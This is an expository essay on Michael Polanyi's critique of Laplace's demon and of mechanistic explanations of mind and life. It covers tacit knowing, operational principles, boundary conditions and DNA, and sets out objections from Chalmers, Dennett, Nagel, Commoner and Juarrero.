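# Michael Polanyi's critique of the Laplacean ideal and of mechanistic explanations of mind

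## Laplace's claim and the ideas Polanyi brought against it

Michael Polanyi (1891–1976) was a Hungarian-born physical chemist who became a philosopher in middle age. In much of his philosophy he attacked the Laplacean ideal, a view of knowledge that he traced to the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace. On this view, anyone with complete knowledge of the particles of matter and the forces between them would know everything. Polanyi replied that such a person would know almost nothing worth knowing. He also argued that physics and chemistry alone cannot explain a machine or a living thing and, against the mathematician Alan Turing, that no machine could have a mind.

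### What Laplace wrote

In 1814 Laplace published *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), which he developed from a 1795 lecture. Near the beginning he imagines an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and can do the necessary calculations. It would express the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom in a single formula. For this intelligence, which later writers nicknamed Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

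The physics behind this is Newton's. Each particle obeys an equation of the form mᵢaᵢ = Fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ), meaning that its mass times its acceleration equals the force on it, which depends on where all the particles are. Given every position and velocity at one moment, the equations have exactly one solution (for well-behaved forces), and it covers the past as well as the future. Laplace mentions only positions and forces, but Polanyi's restatement adds the velocities that the calculation needs.

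Laplace took his confidence from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one comet and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the start of April 1759. It did so within weeks of that date. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. People rely on probabilities because they lack the knowledge the demon would have, which is why the demon appears in a book about probability.

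The passage contains three claims. The first is determinism, the view that the present state of the world fixes its future. Laplace based this on the principle that nothing happens without a cause, and he applied the principle to the human will as well, since a choice made without any motive would be an effect without a cause. The second is that the particles fix every other fact, so two worlds that matched atom for atom would match in everything else, including their living things and their sensations. Philosophers now call this supervenience. The third is that whoever knows the particles knows everything.

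Determinism could be false while the particles still fixed every other fact. Atoms might swerve at random, and everything else might still depend on where they ended up. Even if the particles do fix every other fact, someone who knew all about them could miss most of those facts. The positions of the chess pieces, given the rules, settle whether a king is in checkmate, but a person who had never learned chess could memorise the whole board and not know that the game was over.

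How much of this Laplace himself meant is debatable. *The Laplacian Ideal of Knowledge* (2020), a chapter in a book on Polanyi's thought, attributes to Laplace the tacit belief that whatever cannot be described exactly is an illusion. That goes further than what he wrote. He said the demon would have a formula for movements, and he offered no theory of what frogs or feelings are. But he did hold that human choices are subject to the same necessity as the planets, and he put no limit on "nothing would be uncertain", so the reading has some basis.

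Polanyi's main target was Laplace's claim about knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi wrote that everyone had always admitted that nobody could collect the demon's data or do its calculations. But nobody had doubted that a person who was given the complete atomic configuration of the universe would know from it whatever anyone could want to know. Polanyi disputed this, arguing that a list of atoms answers none of the questions people ask.

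Polanyi's choice of target explains why the usual refutation of Laplace did not impress him. Quantum mechanics, on the standard interpretation, gives only probabilities for many events, which counts against determinism. In *The Study of Man*, an address given in Bombay, Polanyi (1961) called the matter "immaterial". The demon's knowledge, restated in quantum terms, would still be knowledge about atoms, with the same gap between it and anything of interest. *The Laplacian Ideal of Knowledge* devotes many pages to quantum mechanics and to relativity, which abolishes the single universal "now" at which the demon takes its inventory. These are real difficulties for Laplace, but Polanyi's case does not need them, because he granted the demon its data and predictions and asked what it had learned from them.

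### Polanyi's career and the order of his writings

Polanyi came to Manchester in 1933 as a physical chemist. According to Mullins's *An Introduction to Michael Polanyi's Gifford Lectures*, he in effect exchanged his chemistry post for one in social science in March 1948. As professor of social studies, he had more time for philosophy. He gave the Gifford Lectures, a prestigious Scottish series on natural religion in a very broad sense, at Aberdeen in May and June 1951 and in November 1952, having postponed them three times.

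Politics had a good deal to do with Polanyi's change of subject. Mullins describes a man deeply troubled by Europe's slide into totalitarianism, who had also spent years opposing a British movement, influenced by Marxism, to plan scientific research for social ends. Polanyi came to blame modern ideas about science for much of the violence. In the Bombay address he blamed the Laplacean ideal for reducing man to an automaton without feeling or to a bundle of appetites, and for leaving no room for personal responsibility. He quoted three scientists at a 1954 symposium on the brain, Hebb, Kubie and Lashley, who had each denied or explained away consciousness or the knower. He did not think they believed it, because they knew perfectly well that pain exists, but he said they felt obliged as scientists to deny what science could not explain. These charges help explain why Polanyi cared about the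 ideal, but they do not show that it is false, since a true doctrine can have ugly consequences.

The most relevant texts span about twenty years. Polanyi's notes on mind and machine date from 1949, when he and Turing took part in a discussion at Manchester. His main book, *Personal Knowledge*, grew out of the Gifford Lectures and appeared in June 1958. The Bombay address and the paper on tacit knowing followed in 1961 and 1962, then the essay "On the Modern Mind" in 1965 and "Life's Irreducible Structure" in 1968. So Polanyi was arguing against machine minds nearly two decades before he published his best-known account of why physics and chemistry do not explain machines. The dates cannot show which of his views follows from which, but they are a reason not to assume that he deduced his view of minds from his view of watches and steam engines.

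### Reading, and the two kinds of awareness

Polanyi seldom defined his terms and let usage establish them, as Gulick remarks in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, so an example is the best place to start. Someone reading a letter from a friend must see the written words, but she attends *from* them *to* the news they convey. Polanyi calls her awareness of the words subsidiary, because she is aware of them as a means of attending to something else, and her awareness of the news focal, because she attends to the news itself.

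If the reader stops to stare at the letters on the page, at the slope of the handwriting and the places where the ink has thinned, she becomes less aware of the news they convey. Polanyi called a word in use "transparent" and a word under inspection "opaque". He suggested testing this by repeating "table" twenty times while attending to the lips and tongue, which makes the word gradually lose its meaning. He thought that these two kinds of awareness exclude each other, so nobody can rely on a word to convey its meaning while attending wholly to the word itself.

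He did not treat this as an objection to analysis. Someone who studies the grammar of a sentence and then goes back to reading it may understand it better than before. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) also conceded that switching attention to the words hardly ever destroys their meaning completely.

Polanyi used the term "tacit knowing" for relying on some things in order to grasp another, where the knower cannot fully state what she relies on or how she puts it together. Riding a bicycle and recognising a face are examples. Tacit knowing need not be unconscious. Polanyi pointed out that a skier coming down a slope is intensely aware of his body but still cannot say by what principles he stays upright.

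Polanyi called the things we rely on unspecifiable, meaning that we cannot state them completely in explicit terms. The term covers two different situations. In the first, we do not know what the particulars are. Most people, for example, could not list the features by which they recognise a friend. In the second, we can identify the particulars but do not grasp their joint meaning. Someone who knows no Hungarian can copy every letter on a page of it without understanding a word, and more letters, or more accurate ones, would not supply the meaning. The second situation is more relevant to Laplace's claim, because his demon already knows all the particulars.

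Polanyi drew experimental support from psychology. Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary had briefly shown people a series of nonsense syllables and given them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when one of these syllables appeared, but when asked, they could not say which syllables they were. Charles Eriksen attacked the finding in 1956 and, by Polanyi's account, accepted it in 1960. The experiment shows that people can learn to tell things apart without being able to say how, but not that the clues are impossible to state, since the experimenters knew which syllables brought the shock. Polanyi granted that work of this kind covered only a narrow part of the subject and revealed nothing about its structure.

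His more ambitious argument is that explicit knowledge always depends on tacit knowledge, so all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. A cyclist travelling at speed v with an imbalance of angle α can stay upright by steering into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, but Polanyi observed that nobody learns to ride by learning this rule. Similarly, someone who has memorized a driving manual but has never seen a car must still find the pedals, connect the words with them, and practise until he can drive without concentrating on the text. Any rule needs someone to understand and apply it, and if applying it required a further rule, that rule would need applying too.

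Polanyi's account is persuasive as a description of people. The bicycle formula is useless to learners because they cannot measure angles and compute radii while trying to balance. The account's implications are less clear for a device with a tilt sensor and a fast processor, which might balance by using that formula. Polanyi would answer that someone had to build the device and understand what the formula was for. That is true, but it concerns the designer's knowledge rather than how the device balances.

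### Two meanings of "mechanical"

Biologists and philosophers often call an explanation mechanical without saying which of two things they mean. They may mean that it explains a thing by atoms and forces, as in Laplace, or that it explains a thing as one explains a machine, by what its parts do and how they work together. Polanyi thought that confusing the two had done great damage, especially in biology.

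Polanyi's example in 1966 was the watch on his wrist. Its mainspring uncoils, the hairspring and balance wheel control the uncoiling, and the movement turns the hands, which tell the time. He used the term "operational principles" for rules of this sort, which state how the parts together achieve a purpose. Understanding the watch means knowing its purpose and how it achieves it. An account of the forces between its atoms does not include that purpose. It also has no concept of failure, because the atoms of a stopped watch obey the same laws of physics as those of a watch that keeps time, and calling a watch broken requires knowing what it is supposed to do.

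Polanyi held that explanation by working parts does not reduce to explanation by atoms and forces. A watch obeys physical laws, but those laws leave certain things open, such as the shapes of its parts, and the maker's design settles them. Polanyi called these things boundary conditions.

Much of the apparent support for Laplace from biology therefore disappears. A physiologist who explains the heart as a pump, with valves that stop the blood running back, explains it as one would explain a watch. Polanyi wrote that biologists say they explain life by the laws of inanimate nature, but what they actually do, "and do triumphantly ...", is explain some aspects of it by mechanical principles. In the 1962 paper he left open whether all the functions of living things are machine-like, as most biologists then believed. He objected only to the assumption, which he found on both sides of that dispute,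 that showing a function to be machine-like amounts to explaining it by physics and chemistry.

Polanyi thought that neither kind of explanation could account for the mind. A physiologist could map everything that happens in the eyes and brain of a man looking at something and still not see what he sees. His reason was that she looks *at* these events, while the man attends *from* them to the thing in front of him. Polanyi compared them to two people with one telescope, the first admiring Jupiter's moons while the second watches him and notes the laws of optics at work. The physiologist's account goes beyond a list of atoms because she understands the eye and brain as a mechanism of vision, but it still leaves out what the man sees.

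This describes well how two points of view differ, but it is weaker as a proof that the mechanism does not produce the experience. The physiologist would fail to see what the man sees even if the man's brain produced all of it. In a 1962 paper Polanyi had expressly set aside the question of how conscious states arise from nerve processes, and later in the same paper he called it "obvious" that physics cannot account for sentience, without giving a separate argument. The missing argument matters because the people he most wanted to refute on this subject were not Laplaceans. An engineer who compares the brain to a computer explains it by its working parts, and she can accept everything Polanyi wrote about atoms and watches without changing her mind.

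## Why knowing every atom would tell us almost nothing

### From atoms to primroses

Polanyi set out his main argument against Laplace in three pages of *Personal Knowledge* (139–141). He begins by granting the demon its atomic topography, his phrase for the full list of particles with their positions, velocities and forces. From this the demon can calculate the topography at any other date. It can also work out quantities that depend on nothing else, such as the energy E of a region:

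E = ½m₁v₁² + … + ½mₙvₙ² + V(x₁, …, xₙ)

Here m and v are the mass and speed of each particle, and V is the energy stored in the forces between them.

People usually want to know about things other than atoms. In his Bombay address, Polanyi imagined planting some primroses and wondering whether they would flower the next spring. A list of where every atom will be on 1 May would not answer his question, because it doesn't mention primroses. Someone would still have to work out which atoms make up the primroses and whether their arrangement amounts to a flower. Zmyślony (2011) explains in *Geneza koncepcji nauki Michaela Polanyiego* that the primroses' atoms are lost among all the others, and only someone who can see a plant as a whole can pick them out.

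In *Personal Knowledge* Polanyi compared Laplace to a conjuror. While the audience marvels at the demon's feat of calculation, Laplace presents knowledge of all atomic data as if it were knowledge of all experience. Polanyi thought that anyone who noticed the switch would see at once that the demon understands nothing. He said in Bombay that a quantum version of the demon's knowledge would be "just as empty of meaning".

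People had long objected that Laplace's predictions leave no room for free will. In *On the Modern Mind*, Polanyi replied that this objection had only made people doubt whether they have free will and had distracted them from the larger fault in Laplace's ideal. He asked his readers to imagine exchanging all their past experience for a map of every atom and unlimited powers of calculation. They would want to know about things seen, felt, heard and smelt, but nobody can derive a smell from the laws of mechanics. Even with their senses restored, he wrote, they could get no further than the laws of physics and chemistry, which would not enable them to recognise a living thing.

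One of his examples is weaker than it looks. He wrote that the topography would give the energy of a region but would not show whether the things in it had a definite temperature. For a gas of single atoms, however, the temperature T follows from the average energy of motion:

average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT

where k is a constant and v is an atom's speed relative to the gas as a whole. The demon has all the speeds and could take the average at once. Polanyi, as a physical chemist, knew this formula, so he may have meant that nothing in the list suggests taking the average, or shows that it gives a temperature only when the gas has settled down. There is something in that. The physicist Scott, in *A Bridge from Science to Religion Based on Polanyi’s Theory of Knowledge*, points out that Boltzmann and Gibbs derived the laws of pressure and temperature by adding statistical assumptions to the mechanics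 of particles. So the demon needs an idea that its data do not contain, but once it has the idea it needs no more data.

Polanyi asked his audience in Bombay to set aside for the moment whether anyone could infer something about primroses from atomic data. He turned instead to how people use maps. A traveller must find her own position on the map, choose a route and match the route to landmarks, and no map can do this for her. Astronomers do much the same when they measure a planet's position, calculate where it will be and then look for it there. The reading rarely agrees exactly with the calculation, and Polanyi held that no rule can settle whether a discrepancy is an error of observation or a real departure from the theory.

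The history of astronomy supports Polanyi on the need for judgment. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling it, and found Neptune in 1846. They also looked for an unseen planet to explain why Mercury strayed from its path, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. Zmyślony concludes that Laplace's ideal makes sense only if there are people who can pick out statements from the demon's knowledge and apply them to the world, yet the ideal has no place for such people.

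This is a good account of how people do physics, but it applies less well to the demon. The demon takes no readings and has no discrepancies to judge, because Laplace gives it the exact position of everything. The relevant question is how much it could recognise in the data.

### The stones at Abergele

In chapter 3 of *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi describes the garden of the railway station at Abergele, where white pebbles on the lawn spell out a greeting to travellers entering Wales. He used the pebbles to discuss order and chance, but they also make a good test of what the demon could know. The topography gives the position of every atom in the garden and the forces acting on it. Since the demon can calculate backwards as well as forwards, it also knows the path by which each atom got there.

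The list does not divide the atoms into pebbles, grass and soil. The demon needs a rule to pick out a pebble, for example that atoms belong to one object if they hold together when pushed. With this modest addition, the demon could use the forces in the topography to find where each pebble ends.

Seeing that someone arranged the pebbles on purpose takes more. It might seem enough to show that chance could hardly have produced the pattern. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that there are 500 pebbles and 10,000 places where a pebble could lie. The number of possible arrangements is then

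10,000! / (500! × 9,500!) ≈ 10⁸⁶⁰

so pebbles thrown down at random would form this exact pattern about once in 10⁸⁶⁰ throws. But Polanyi pointed out that if the pebbles later became scattered over the garden, their new arrangement would be just as improbable, and nobody would think it deliberate. The improbability impresses us only because we can recognise the greeting as a distinctive pattern in the first place. The demon could do without the statistics, since it knows that a certain cluster of atoms carried each pebble into place. To call the result deliberate, though, it would have to know that the cluster was a man with a purpose, and that he differed in this respect from a stream that washes stones into a line.

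The message also requires a language. A traveller who knew no English might see that somebody had laid out the pebbles on purpose but not know what they meant. Polanyi similarly observed that chemical tests on a printed page cannot reveal the content of the text. *The Laplacian Ideal of Knowledge* quotes a passage from his book *The Study of Man* in which he included written records and spoken messages among the things the demon would miss, along with houses, roads and food.

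### What the demon could work out if it had the concepts

Polanyi wrote in *Personal Knowledge* that full data on a frog's atoms would teach us nothing about the animal "unless we knew it previously as a frog", a sentence that *The Laplacian Ideal of Knowledge* also quotes. The exception is a large concession, because if Laplace's demon knew what frogs, hands and languages were, it could use its unlimited powers of calculation to find everything in its data that fitted.

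The philosopher David Chalmers developed this thought in *Constructing the World* (2012), which opens with Laplace's demon. He asks what limited set of truths would let an ideal reasoner work out all the others. He thinks physical truths alone may not be enough, so he adds three things. The reasoner needs truths about what conscious experiences are like, because someone who had never seen colour could know all the physics of light without knowing what red looks like. It also needs to be told which person it is and what time is "now", which a description of the whole world from outside leaves out. Finally, it needs the statement that the list is complete, because no list of what exists can show by itself that nothing else does. Chalmers argues that all other truths follow from this set, including ordinary facts about frogs and railway stations.

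Chalmers thinks an ideal reasoner could apply all its concepts to fully described cases without having definitions of them. Philosophers, for example, have never agreed on a definition of knowledge, but most people who hear a full description of a case can say whether the person in it knows something or has merely guessed right. Polanyi could welcome this, since he too held that people use concepts without being able to state rules for them.

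Polanyi and Chalmers also agree that physics does not supply the experience of colours and smells. Polanyi said that even with this experience the demon would be unable to recognise a living thing, whereas Chalmers says that it would recognise everything. Chalmers has the stronger argument. He imagines a device, the Cosmoscope, that stores all the information in his stock and can show its user any part of the world from any angle. Anyone who knew what a primrose looked like could point it at Polanyi's garden on 1 May and see whether the primroses were in flower.

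Polanyi could reply that the user is then relying on her familiarity with primroses, which she did not get from the atoms. That is correct, and it refutes the claim that someone who knew only the particles would know everything. But it does not show that there is anything about primroses that a demon could not work out if it knew what they are.

It is harder to say whether the demon could arrive at the concepts by itself. In 1952 Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece, without a bilingual text, largely by studying which signs occurred together and where. But he already knew Greek and what sort of records a palace might keep. The demon could certainly discover that marks shaped like the pebbles at Abergele tend to go with certain sounds all over Britain. But it would also discover countless other regularities, most of no interest to anyone, and would need some way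 to choose among them.

Daniel Dennett, who held a mechanistic view of the mind, argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that a pattern is real if some description of the data uses it and is shorter than listing the data piece by piece. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five squares, the glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who applied the rule to every square would predict the whole grid correctly and might never notice a glider, but noticing gliders would let them predict much of what happens with far less work.

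Dennett had already made the same point about people in "True Believers" (1981). He imagined Martians who, like Laplace's demon, could predict all human behaviour from physics. When a stockbroker ordered 500 shares of General Motors, they could foresee every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. They would still miss something real if they did not see that many other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

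This is very close to Polanyi's complaint, but Dennett drew a different conclusion from it. The grid in the Game of Life is entirely mechanical, and people have designed patterns in it that work as computers. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns that we rely on to predict what people will do, and a machine can have them too. A chess computer has them, for example, if the best way to predict its moves is to treat it as wanting to win. A physical description can therefore leave out beliefs even in a world where everything with beliefs is a mechanism, so Polanyi needed a separate argument to show that minds are not mechanisms.

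### Which of Laplace's claims survive

Polanyi's argument does not refute determinism, which he granted for the sake of the discussion. Determinism has other problems besides quantum mechanics. Laplace thought that an air molecule's path was as certain as a planet's. Scott calculated that predicting the molecules in an ordinary sample of air for one second would take data and laws accurate to 150 million digits. Before modern physics, the best evidence for Newton's laws confirmed them to six or eight digits. Dropping a pencil on a table alters the earth's velocity at about the thirtieth digit. Success with comets therefore gave Laplace very little evidence about molecules, although these figures do not show that molecules move at random.

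The claim that the particles fix every other fact also survives. The psychologist John Beloff, quoted by the Polanyi scholar Jha, told Polanyi that a theory of knowledge could not have "any ontological implications whatever", meaning that it could not settle what exists apart from the knower. Beloff was defending the consistency of materialism, on which a gas is nothing more than its parts, even if someone who studied the parts might never think of it as a gas. His objection succeeds against the argument from primroses, because the demon's failure to notice a flower does not show that the flower depends on anything besides atoms.

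The greeting at Abergele shows that this claim has to cover more than the atoms in the garden. A landslide could leave pebbles in the same positions, and they would not be a greeting from anyone. But a world that matched ours in every atom throughout its history would contain the same stationmaster and the same speakers of English, and it is hard to see how its pebbles could mean anything different. Whether the physical facts also settle consciousness is more controversial. Chalmers himself argues elsewhere that a world could match ours physically and contain no experience, but his argument needs further premises.

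Only Laplace's claim about knowledge fails. Polanyi, Chalmers and Dennett agree that someone who knew all about the particles and nothing else would not know everything.

### Why Polanyi thought the ideal dangerous

Polanyi feared what would happen if people based their picture of human beings on the Laplacean ideal and acted on it. He called this a "menace to all cultural values, including those of science", in a sentence that Mark Mitchell quotes in a book excerpt published by Mars Hill Audio. He included science because it depends on people who care about the truth and trust their own judgment of what is worth investigating, and a world of atoms alone has no place for such care or judgment.

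Polanyi did not think the Laplacean ideal spoils everyday research. In 1965 he granted that biologists do sound work while professing false principles, and even that some valuable research may need absurd assumptions. Neurologists who record from the brain with microscopic electrodes, for example, may do better to forget that the nervous system belongs to someone who feels. He compared such scientists to Cosmas, a sixth-century merchant turned monk who drew the world in the shape of the tabernacle of Moses but would never have used that map to travel to India. The danger comes when people act on the false principles. A strict behaviourist, who studies only outward behaviour, can mention complaints of pain but not pain itself. Such a behaviourist could describe medicine only as a way of stopping complaints. Polanyi noted that there are more effective ways to stop complaints than medicine,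 though he added that behaviourists do not intend any such thing.

Polanyi's explanation of political violence starts from an excess of moral feeling. In a lecture reviewed by Hamilton, in *Morality and Social Progress*, he said that the "hunger for brotherhood and righteousness" had never had so much power over people's minds. Scientific scepticism meanwhile led them to regard moral ideals as illusions or hypocrisy. People who felt the hunger and accepted the scepticism could not openly appeal to justice, so they put their moral passion into something that sounded scientific. Polanyi called this moral inversion. His chief example was the Marxist revolutionary, who trusts that a mechanism of history will destroy capitalism without the help of noble motives. A longing for justice still drives him but no longer restrains him, because he recognises no moral standard by which to judge his methods.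 One objection is that Britain and the United States had plenty of scientific sceptics and no totalitarian revolution. Polanyi answered in *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) that the British and Americans had been reluctant to follow their sceptical principles to the end. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why other nations were less reluctant, and defeat in war and economic collapse are likely causes. In 1965 Polanyi denied that economic circumstances had produced these upheavals, arguing that the ideas of the Russian Revolution had spread to countries with very different economies. But their spread does not show that scepticism brought their followers to power.

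## Why machines and living things are not explained by physics and chemistry alone

### Explaining a clock

Polanyi's argument about machines and living things concerned what physics and chemistry can explain, whereas the argument from primroses was about what someone could learn from a list of atoms.

In chapter 11 of *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi pointed out that people explain a machine's failures and its successes differently. If a clock stops, they look for a physical cause, such as rust or a snapped spring. If it keeps good time, they cite its operational principle: a falling weight drives the wheels, the pendulum lets one tooth pass at each swing, and the hands count the swings. In *Emergence and Steps Toward Neo-Polanyianism*, Gulick quotes Polanyi's general statement that lower levels "account for their failures, but they cannot account for their success".

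The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. A pendulum of length L swings there and back in a time

T = 2π√(L/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A steel rod lengthens in the heat, so a clock that is right in cool weather loses about five seconds a day when the temperature rises by 10°C. Physics predicts this, but from the same formula it predicts the regular swings in cool weather equally well. It explains the clock's motion in both cases, and in neither case does it explain why the motion counts as right or wrong.

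Polanyi made a stronger argument when he observed that clocks have no physical description in common. Some use a pendulum, others dripping water or a quartz crystal, so a full physical description of one clock would exclude nearly all the others. He pointed out that inventors avoid naming particular materials and dimensions in their patents, because they want to cover every device that works on the same principle.

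### How a design can govern a machine

In *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968), Polanyi explained how a design can govern a machine without breaking any law of physics. His example was Galileo's experiment with balls on a slope. A solid ball that rolls without slipping down a slope of angle θ has the acceleration

a = (5/7) g sin θ

The law relates the acceleration to the angle, but it does not determine the angle, which Galileo chose. The angle is a boundary condition, like the shape of a watch's parts, and Polanyi held that a boundary condition is always "extraneous to the process which it delimits".

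Galileo restricted nature to observe it, whereas the maker of a machine restricts it to serve a purpose. A clockmaker, for example, cuts wheels to shapes that put gravity and friction to use. The finished clock is under dual control, because the laws of physics govern its materials and its design governs what those laws leave open. The writer Colin Duriez (1969), in a response to Polanyi's work, illustrated the difference with a car that a junkyard has crushed into a cube. The metal obeys the same laws as it did on the freeway, he remarked, but the design no longer controls anything.

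Polanyi distinguished two types of boundary, only one of which makes a machine. In the test-tube type, people are interested in what the boundary contains, as a cook is interested in the soup in a saucepan. The machine type interests people because of what the boundary itself achieves. He admitted that a shift of attention can sometimes turn one type into the other.

### From organs to DNA

Physiologists define organs by what they do to keep the animal alive, so Polanyi thought that a body's structure harnesses its chemistry much as a clock's design harnesses gravity. But he saw a weakness in the comparison, since nobody shapes a heart as a clockmaker shapes a wheel. To address this, he compared DNA to an engineer's blueprint, because its sequence of bases guides the body's growth.

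He then argued that the forces within the molecule cannot dictate this sequence if it is to carry information. To illustrate, take a stretch of ten bases, each equally likely to be any of the four. The number of possible sequences is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 = 2²⁰

so picking out one of them takes 20 bits, or twenty yes-or-no answers. If chemical forces allowed only one sequence, there would be nothing to pick out and the stretch would carry 0 bits. There are cases in between. If one base turned up 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each, ten bases would carry about 13.6 bits. A crystal is highly ordered but carries almost no information in this sense, because its atoms settle into the arrangement with the least energy. Polanyi compared DNA to a printed page, on which the chemistry of ink and paper does not determine the order of the words.

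He acknowledged that this calculation measures only how much a sequence could convey. A page of jumbled words may score as high as a page that makes sense, and a random string of bases may score as high as a working gene. The gene's sequence is meaningful because it helps to build an organism.

Holton, Polanyi and colleagues debated the argument in New York on 30 December 1967, in a panel that the journal *Zygon* printed as *Do Life Processes Transcend Physics and Chemistry?* The biologist Barry Commoner, who was on the panel, agreed with Polanyi that life goes beyond chemistry but rejected this argument for it. He said that molecular biologists had a sound explanation of a DNA molecule's sequence, which is that forces from another molecule determine it. When a cell copies its DNA, each base on the old strand normally pairs with only one of the four kinds of base, so the old strand determines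 the new strand's sequence.

Commoner's objection is good because, although the forces along a single strand do not determine its sequence, the chemistry of copying does. Tracing the copies back through the generations leads to mutations and natural selection. Polanyi called the evolutionary origin of the sequence irrelevant. It is irrelevant to whether DNA can act as a code, but it matters a great deal to whether physical processes can explain why an organism has the DNA it has.

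### Levels, and the roundness of the sun

Polanyi thought dual control could occur many times in the same thing. His example was a spoken composition, with five levels: voice, words, sentences, style and the composition as a whole. The rules at each level leave choices open, and the next level settles them. An English speaker can pronounce "blick" as easily as "brick", but only "brick" is in the vocabulary. The vocabulary permits any string of words, and grammar rules most of them out. Grammar still permits clumsy sentences, which good style excludes, and style leaves open what is said, which is settled by the composition as a whole.

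Polanyi found a similar series in animals. The processes that keep an animal alive do not determine how it uses its muscles. Muscles can contract in many combinations, and instinct organises some of these into behaviour such as walking. Intelligence can modify instinctive behaviour, and in humans responsible choice can direct intelligence. Each level depends on those below it, but he held that the laws of the lower levels cannot account for it.

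Gulick objects that a speaker composes a speech by starting with what she wants to say, not by starting with sounds and working up. He adds that Polanyi's five levels reflect his own interests, and that another analyst might have chosen the speaker's ideas or political ambitions instead. The order of composition doesn't affect Polanyi's claim, which was that phonetics does not determine vocabulary. The second objection is more damaging, because if the levels depend on the analyst's interests, they are poor evidence that reality itself has layers.

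Polanyi accepted that some wholes are reducible even though they have properties their parts lack. For example, the sun is round although its parts are not. Gravity explains this roundness completely, even though the law of gravitation contains no reference to spheres. Gravity will pull a large enough mass into a ball from almost any starting arrangement, whereas very few arrangements of brass and steel make a clock. An explanation of the clock therefore has to include the particular arrangement of its parts as well as the laws of physics.

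### Does it follow that a machine is irreducible?

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who was also on the panel, accepted that explanations need particular arrangements, but he denied that this made machines special. He said that every scientific explanation combines laws with a statement of the conditions in which they operate. Polanyi replied with a point about equations. The law for a falling stone gives only its acceleration, −g. Solving the equation gives the stone's height x at time t:

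x = x₀ + v₀t − ½gt²

Here x₀ is the starting height and v₀ the starting velocity. These are constants of integration, and nobody can derive them from the law. Polanyi said all his boundary conditions were of this kind.

Nagel agreed about the constants but called Polanyi's requirement for an explanation "excessive". He argued that if an explanation had to derive its starting conditions from the laws, nobody could explain anything, not even the fall of a stone. He gave the example of a river, whose banks help determine how the water flows. The position of the banks does not follow from the laws of hydrodynamics, but physics still explains the flow, and in another investigation it might explain the banks too.

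This objection applies even more strongly to Laplace. The intelligence he imagined knows the laws of physics and also x₀ and v₀ for every atom in the clock. The shape of a cogwheel is just the arrangement of its atoms, so the intelligence could calculate every movement of the clock and, working backwards, every movement of the clockmaker's hands. Polanyi showed that the laws of physics alone do not explain a clock, but Laplace never supposed that they did.

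The demon might still not know that the thing is a clock, but this repeats the argument about meaning. Polanyi's distinction between a machine and a test tube depends on the same argument, since he drew it by asking what people are interested in. John Platt, a biophysicist on the panel, supported the view that life goes beyond physics with an example from Donald MacKay. Someone could understand all the physics of a neon tube without realising that it spells "Joe's Bar and Grill". But the physics of the tube accounts for all the light it gives off, even though it doesn't cover people's ability to read the sign.

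Under questioning, Polanyi also weakened his distinction between living and lifeless things. He told Nagel that inanimate nature contains irreducible systems too, including moist air in which raindrops form. Living things differ, he said, because they contain vastly more information per cubic centimetre. This makes the difference one of degree, and the amount of information cannot by itself distinguish living things, since random DNA can contain as much as a gene. In the essay published the following June, he again called the difference a "discontinuity". He conceded that geology and astronomy also have boundary conditions, but classed them with those of a test tube.

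### Can matter set its own boundaries?

Unlike a clock, an organism has no maker, so Polanyi needed to say where its boundary conditions come from. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "no level can gain control over its own boundary conditions". The philosopher Alicia Juarrero takes this to mean that something outside must set them, and argues in *Downward Causation* that later work in chemistry has shown otherwise.

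She starts with a case that fits Polanyi's view. If a pan of water is heated evenly from below, the water suddenly forms a pattern of rolling hexagonal cells once the difference in temperature is large enough. The pattern then constrains how each molecule moves, but someone outside supplied the pan and the heat. Her counterexample is the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture of chemicals that changes back and forth between red and blue. In a simplified scheme, one step is

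2X + Y → 3X

so the substance X helps to make more of itself. Several such steps form a loop, and Juarrero argues that the loop creates the conditions that keep the pattern going, without an outside agent.

The reaction does need supplies from outside, and Agler notes in *Emergence from Within and Without* that reactions of this type stop when the ingredients run out. But nobody has to arrange the molecules into waves, which is enough to refute the claim that a lower level can never produce its own constraints. Juarrero also thinks the example shows that wholes have causal powers of their own. This is less clear, because chemists can reproduce the waves by calculating how fast the substances react and spread, so the waves may be reducible in the same way as the roundness of the sun.

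Agler also thinks that Juarrero's criticism may not fit Polanyi's view of living things. Polanyi drew on the work of the embryologist Hans Driesch. In 1891 Driesch separated the two cells of a young sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva, unlike the halves of a machine. Polanyi concluded that embryos combine machine-like parts with a power to regulate themselves as wholes, which suggests an internal source of order. But Agler finds that Polanyi sometimes wrote as if embryos strove for success, and concedes that Juarrero is right if Polanyi meant a special vital force.

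### What guides an embryo's growth

Polanyi doubted that DNA alone could direct growth. A blueprint does not build a house, and he thought turning DNA's instructions into a body required further causes "not specifiable in terms of physics and chemistry". Besides Driesch's sea urchins, he cited Paul Weiss's discovery that scattered embryonic cells grow into a fragment of the organ they came from when lumped together. Weiss and Hans Spemann had attributed such abilities to a "field" that guides the cells. Polanyi expected biologists to find the evidence for fields convincing once they stopped treating fields as a threat to mechanism.

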